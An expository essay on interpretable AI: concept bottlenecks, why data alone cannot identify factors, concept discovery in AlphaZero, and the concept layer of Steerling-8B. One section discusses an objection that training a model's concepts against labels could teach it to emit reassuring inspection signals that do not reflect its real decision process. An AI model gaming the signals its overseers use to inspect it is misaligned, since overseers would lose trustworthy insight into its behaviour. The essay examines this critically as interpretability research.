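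The model then has to link each name to the images. A post-hoc bottleneck leaves a trained encoder unchanged and finds a direction in the encoder's vector space for each name, using either example images or CLIP's text vector for the name. An image's score for a concept is the dot product of its vector with that direction. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) trains a new layer so that each unit's scores across the training images follow CLIP's scores for how similar those images are to one name.

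Lists from language models can include properties that no photograph shows. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) point out in *Concepts from Representations* that any list written in advance also fails to account for the encoder. If an encoder represents spatial relations badly, its scores for a concept like "beak above the eye line" will be unreliable, however sensible the concept sounds.

### When a concept is missing

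An incomplete list of concepts reduces accuracy and can also distort the concepts on it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and tracks two distances, one to each pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But if the traveller descends and measures both distances along the smaller sphere at that depth, both shrink, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

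They call a hidden concept frustrating if its relations to two known concepts conflict with the relation between those two. Let Z be the similarity between the directions of the known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the hidden direction. There is frustration when

$$\mathrm{sign}(Z) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

For the traveller, Z is negative because the distances oppose each other. Depth opposes both, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. If S₁ is −0.6 and S₂ is −0.5, the strength of the frustration is 0.3.

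A sparse autoencoder supplies the candidate hidden directions. Parisini and colleagues also replace the usual cosine similarity with a measure that gives more weight to directions that affect the network's answer, especially on examples where the network is unsure. In 50 simulations, this measure distinguished a round world from a flat one, while cosine similarity did not.

They also derived the best accuracy that a model can reach when a concept is missing. In a simple case, the answer depends on whether the sum of a known and a hidden quantity is positive. The hidden quantity equals r times the known one plus independent variation. If that variation and the known quantity both have a variance of 1, the best accuracy from the known quantity alone is

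$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan|1 + r|$$

This gives 81% for r = 0.5, 75% for r = 0 and 65% for r = −0.5. In this case, a missing concept does more harm when it opposes the known one, and frustration lowers accuracy mainly by creating this opposition. On 600 artificial datasets, frustration made concept bottlenecks less accurate and their concept predictions worse. An unrestricted network did about equally well whether the hidden concepts opposed or reinforced the known ones.

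The evidence from real data is weaker. One task was to detect sarcasm in headlines from positive and negative sentiment, with sentiment intensity as the missing concept. Another was to tell gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the missing concept. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two, but only just significantly (p = 0.049). Parisini and colleagues also knew beforehand which concept was missing, whereas a developer with an incomplete list would have to recognise it among the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder.

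### Naming what an encoder already represents

Gong and colleagues avoid some of these gaps by building the list from the encoder. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors and collect the images that activate each item most.
2. Ask a multimodal language model to describe these images, propose names, and give low scores to names that aren't visible or that describe only the background.
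3. Choose names one at a time so that their text vectors, added in suitable amounts, reproduce the image vectors as closely as possible.
4. Rewrite each image vector as a sum of a few of these text vectors, discard the remainder, and fit a linear layer to the sum.

Averaged over eleven image classification tests, Gong and colleagues reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for an ordinary linear probe and 85.7% for LaBo, a bottleneck that takes its concepts from a language model. In this comparison, discovery recovers about three quarters of the accuracy lost by using the given list. High accuracy doesn't show that the names are right, since Tapli and colleagues obtained it even with random strings. The limit of a few names per image reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

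### Why data alone can't single out the factors

A search for concepts is less reliable because it does not always reach the same answer, however much data it has. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a set of images, such as size and colour, from the images alone.

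The idea of the proof needs only two factors. Suppose every image shows a square that varies in size, s, and brightness, b. Both are measured from their averages, are independent and follow the same bell curve. Plotted as points, the squares form a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{s + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A square with s = 1 and b = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. Because the cloud is round, u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that describes each square by u and v, then converts them back to size and brightness before drawing it, produces the same images with the same frequencies. So no number of images can show whether the factors are size and brightness or two mixtures of them.

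Any other angle works too, so there are infinitely many alternatives. If the factors don't follow a bell curve, one can stretch each axis separately until they do, turn the axes, and undo the stretching. The theorem shows that the data alone can't distinguish the factors from their mixtures, though a method may still learn the factors. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

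#### What restores a unique answer

Later proofs add assumptions that make the factors identifiable, meaning that only one set of factors fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as reordering. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each example comes with extra observed information, such as the time, and that the spread of the factors changes with that information in sufficiently varied ways.

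The squares show why this helps. Suppose size and brightness both have a variance of 1 by day, but the variance of brightness rises to 4 at night. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 0 by day and (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 at night. Size and brightness are independent at both times, while u and v are independent only by day. Comparing day and night therefore rules out the turned axes without anyone labelling the squares by size.

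*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that a method can also recover the factors from pairs of images that share some of them, given how many factors differ but not which ones. Contrastive training has a weaker guarantee. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proved that, under certain conditions, this training separates the factors changed by alterations to the images from those left unchanged. It doesn't separate the unchanged factors from one another.

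Sparse autoencoders rely on each factor being absent from most examples. If the vectors are sums of directions, one for each factor, the points then look like a cross instead of a disc, and the arms of the cross lie along those directions. In practice, sparsity has not been enough to make the results stable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite experiments in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different sets of features.

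These results make the choice between a given vocabulary and discovery less absolute. Discovery needs some outside information to favour one set of factors over others, but this can be much less information than a list of concepts.

### Chess concepts without names

A given vocabulary can contain only what people have already named. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player, so it may well use ideas that no chess book contains. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for such ideas.

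For a given position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with others it had searched and rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's vectors, with as few non-zero entries as possible, along which the chosen continuation scored higher than the rejected ones. They then kept only the concepts that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if they could describe it better using AlphaZero's games than using human games. It counted as teachable if training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the concept improved its moves in other positions of the same type.

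Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen for these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same types. All four improved. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or just got used to the puzzles, and they might have learned some other pattern the positions share. Still, the study is a good example of discovery turning up something useful that a human vocabulary would probably have missed.

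The grandmasters learned from positions and moves instead of definitions, much as Chang hoped networks would learn from exemplars. Chess also offers an unusually clear check on whether a concept is worth learning, because players who understand it should find better moves. There is often no comparable test for an unfamiliar direction in an image encoder.

### Steerling-8B's three parts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with eight billion weights that combines a given vocabulary with discovery. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of always predicting the next one. Just before the output, a concept layer divides the network's vector h into three parts:

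$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The known part, k̂, is a sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. The discovered part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The leftover, ε, is the rest of h. A token's score is the dot product of h with the token's output vector, so each part adds its own term to the score.

Suppose h is (3, 2) and the output vector for "goal" is (1, 0.5). The concept "sport" has the vector (2, 0) and an activity of 0.9, so it supplies (1.8, 0). A discovered concept supplies (0.5, 1), so the leftover is (0.7, 1). The contributions to "goal" are 1.8 from "sport", 1.0 from the discovered concept and 1.2 from the leftover, which add up to 4.0.

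Training encourages the network to use these parts as intended. One loss compares the known concepts with their labels, another trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss, and a third penalises correlation between the two groups. Training also switches off the leftover at random so that the model can't depend on it too heavily. To limit leakage, training often feeds forward the correct labels instead of the model's own predictions, then gradually stops doing so in the final stages.

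#### Labelling a trillion tokens

No existing vocabulary was large enough, so Madsen and colleagues built one from the training text. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one, which produced about 14 million different tags. They sorted these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to passages and used it to label about 11 billion of them.

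The network receives this vocabulary ready-made, but nobody wrote it down in advance. It came from clustering text that a language model had already described, so it probably reflects what that model tends to mention.

The labels apply to passages, while the network's concepts are active on individual tokens. To compare them, training computes the probability that a concept is active on at least one token. If its activity on three tokens is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78.

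Madsen and colleagues tested the names by showing people only the words most strongly associated with a concept. People judged 55% of these word lists to form a recognisable concept and 17% to be incoherent. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names at 3.98 out of 5 for fit, names written by other people at 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts at 2.72. These results are good evidence that most of the names suit the passages, but they don't show whether the network's vectors for those concepts match the names.

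#### What the discovered concepts represent

To interpret a discovered concept, researchers list the tokens whose scores it raises most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes discovered concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for typing errors. Discovered concepts typically scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a combined measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones, although a language model rated the two groups as similarly crisp and useful.

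Guide Labs argues that there are infinitely many ways to divide an ordinary model's vectors into features, and that no method applied after training can determine which is right. This argument is close to Locatello's theorem, but it also applies to Steerling's discovered concepts. Their training separates them from the labelled concepts but does little to favour one set over the many others that would fit.

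The concept vectors overlap, although Madsen and colleagues say that giving each concept its own vector avoids superposition. Nearly 135,000 vectors cannot all be orthogonal in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the vectors for discovered concepts are all combinations of 256 shared vectors. The final model limits the resulting interference by using at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts for each token.

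### Comparisons with ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues trained small diffusion models and small next-token models, with and without the concept layer. They varied the amount of computation by a factor of about a thousand and fitted curves to the loss. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which announced this work, describes the result as "a small constant gap" between interpretable models and their ordinary counterparts.

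The fitted curves are not quite parallel. The loss of the next-token models scaled as computation to the power −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smallest models, which the concept layer burdens most, rather than to an advantage that would eventually let models with the layer overtake the others. The layer makes up about 89% of the weights when the rest of the network has ten million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The results show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't measure the penalty at large scale, because reaching Steerling-8B required extending the curves about a thousandfold. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the forecast of 2.61.

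Nobody trained an eight-billion-weight model on the same data without the concept layer, so the only comparison at full size is with other developers' models. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them different, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Training computation (Steerling-8B = 1) | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
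|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

LLaDA is the most similar model, since it also uses diffusion. It scored 10 points higher as a base model and 21 points higher after instruction training. The concept layer may not be the cause of this gap, because Madsen and colleagues found that they had included too little mathematics and code and had hidden too many tokens late in training. The table shows that a model with a concept layer can match some older models of its size, but it can't show how much, if at all, the layer lowers scores.

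They also report that four measures of interpretability improve with scale. One of these, the loss on the known concepts, reached 0.002, but a model could score almost as well without reading the text. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each test passage, so giving every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would yield a loss of about 0.0022. Better evidence that Steerling-8B recognises the known concepts is that it ranks passages that contain a concept above passages that don't 96.2% of the time, according to Guide Labs.

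### Do the labels describe what drives the model?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a sceptical reader objected that training the model's concepts to match labels could make it "appear interpretable" even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The reader called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training may teach a model to produce reassuring signals that do not reflect how it makes decisions.

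Madsen and colleagues come closest to a reply when they distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Causal faithfulness means that the concept is part of the computation and that its stated contribution predicts what happens when someone changes the concept. Semantic faithfulness means that the label correctly describes what the concept's vector represents. They claim causal faithfulness by design, since each concept is a term in the sum that produces the output. They accept that semantic faithfulness can fail, for instance if a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender.

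This answers only part of the objection, because the sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. Suppose "sport" in the earlier example had the vector (0, 2) and so supplied (0, 1.8). The leftover would become (2.5, −0.8), and the contributions to "goal" would be 0.9, 1.0 and 2.1, which still add up to 4.0. Because the leftover absorbs any error, other evidence is needed to support the labels.

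Guide Labs reports that known and discovered concepts together account for over 84% of the contributions to each token's score, and that removing the leftover from the trained model has only a small effect on several tests. This suggests that much of the model's output depends on the concept layer. But the 84% figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, and it doesn't show whether contributions cancel. If the known part adds 10, the discovered part subtracts 9 and the leftover adds 1, the concepts' share is 95%, yet the leftover supplies half of the final score of 2.

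One of the team's own experiments supports the worry about labels. They phased out the correct labels while training a smaller model, until it relied entirely on its own concept predictions. A language model rated how well each concept's strongest tokens matched its name, and the average was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when correct labels were still used half the time. The smaller model's capabilities were unaffected, so labels can stop matching their concepts without any change in ordinary test scores. Steerling-8B avoided this problem, scoring 3.8, although the last stages of its training also relied on its own predictions.

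Steering, or adding a concept's vector inside the network to change the output, is a more direct test. After the main training run, steering expressed the chosen concept slightly more strongly than a written prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised the concept score to 1.25 and the text quality score to 1.06. This training makes steering more useful, but the higher scores are weaker evidence that the concepts already drove the output, because the model had learned to react to them.

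The objection is therefore too strong if it means that the concepts have no effect, but it is reasonable to doubt whether each label fully describes what its concept represents. The concept layer also comes after all 32 layers of the network, so it can show that "sport" raised the score of "goal", but not how the network identified the passage as being about sport.

### General methods and built-in structure

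The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a broader reason to doubt built-in concepts in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, he wrote, but general methods of search and learning overtook those systems as computers became faster. He recommended building systems that can make discoveries, rather than building in what people have already discovered.

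Much of the evidence on accuracy fits this view. CLIP recognises new classes without a table of attributes, linear probes beat bottlenecks on both clean and damaged images, and slots lost most of their advantage when Kapl and colleagues used a larger model to answer the questions. Madsen and colleagues trained a small model without the leftover, so that everything had to pass through known or discovered concepts. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, compared with 36% for the version with a leftover.

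Steerling-8B is a weaker counterexample to Sutton's advice than its scaling curves make it seem, because the discovered concepts and the leftover let the network learn almost anything the labels omit. Its vocabulary also came from clustering millions of machine-written tags, which is closer to what Sutton advises than to having experts compile a list.

But Sutton's argument is about performance, and people also want concepts so they can understand and correct a network. More computation doesn't remove the ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues identified, since the turned axes fit the squares equally well however many images a model sees. A very capable network might still represent the world in factors that match no human word, as AlphaZero apparently does in chess. Some outside information has to favour the factors people use, whether it comes from labels, pairs of images or later lessons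 like those the grandmasters received.
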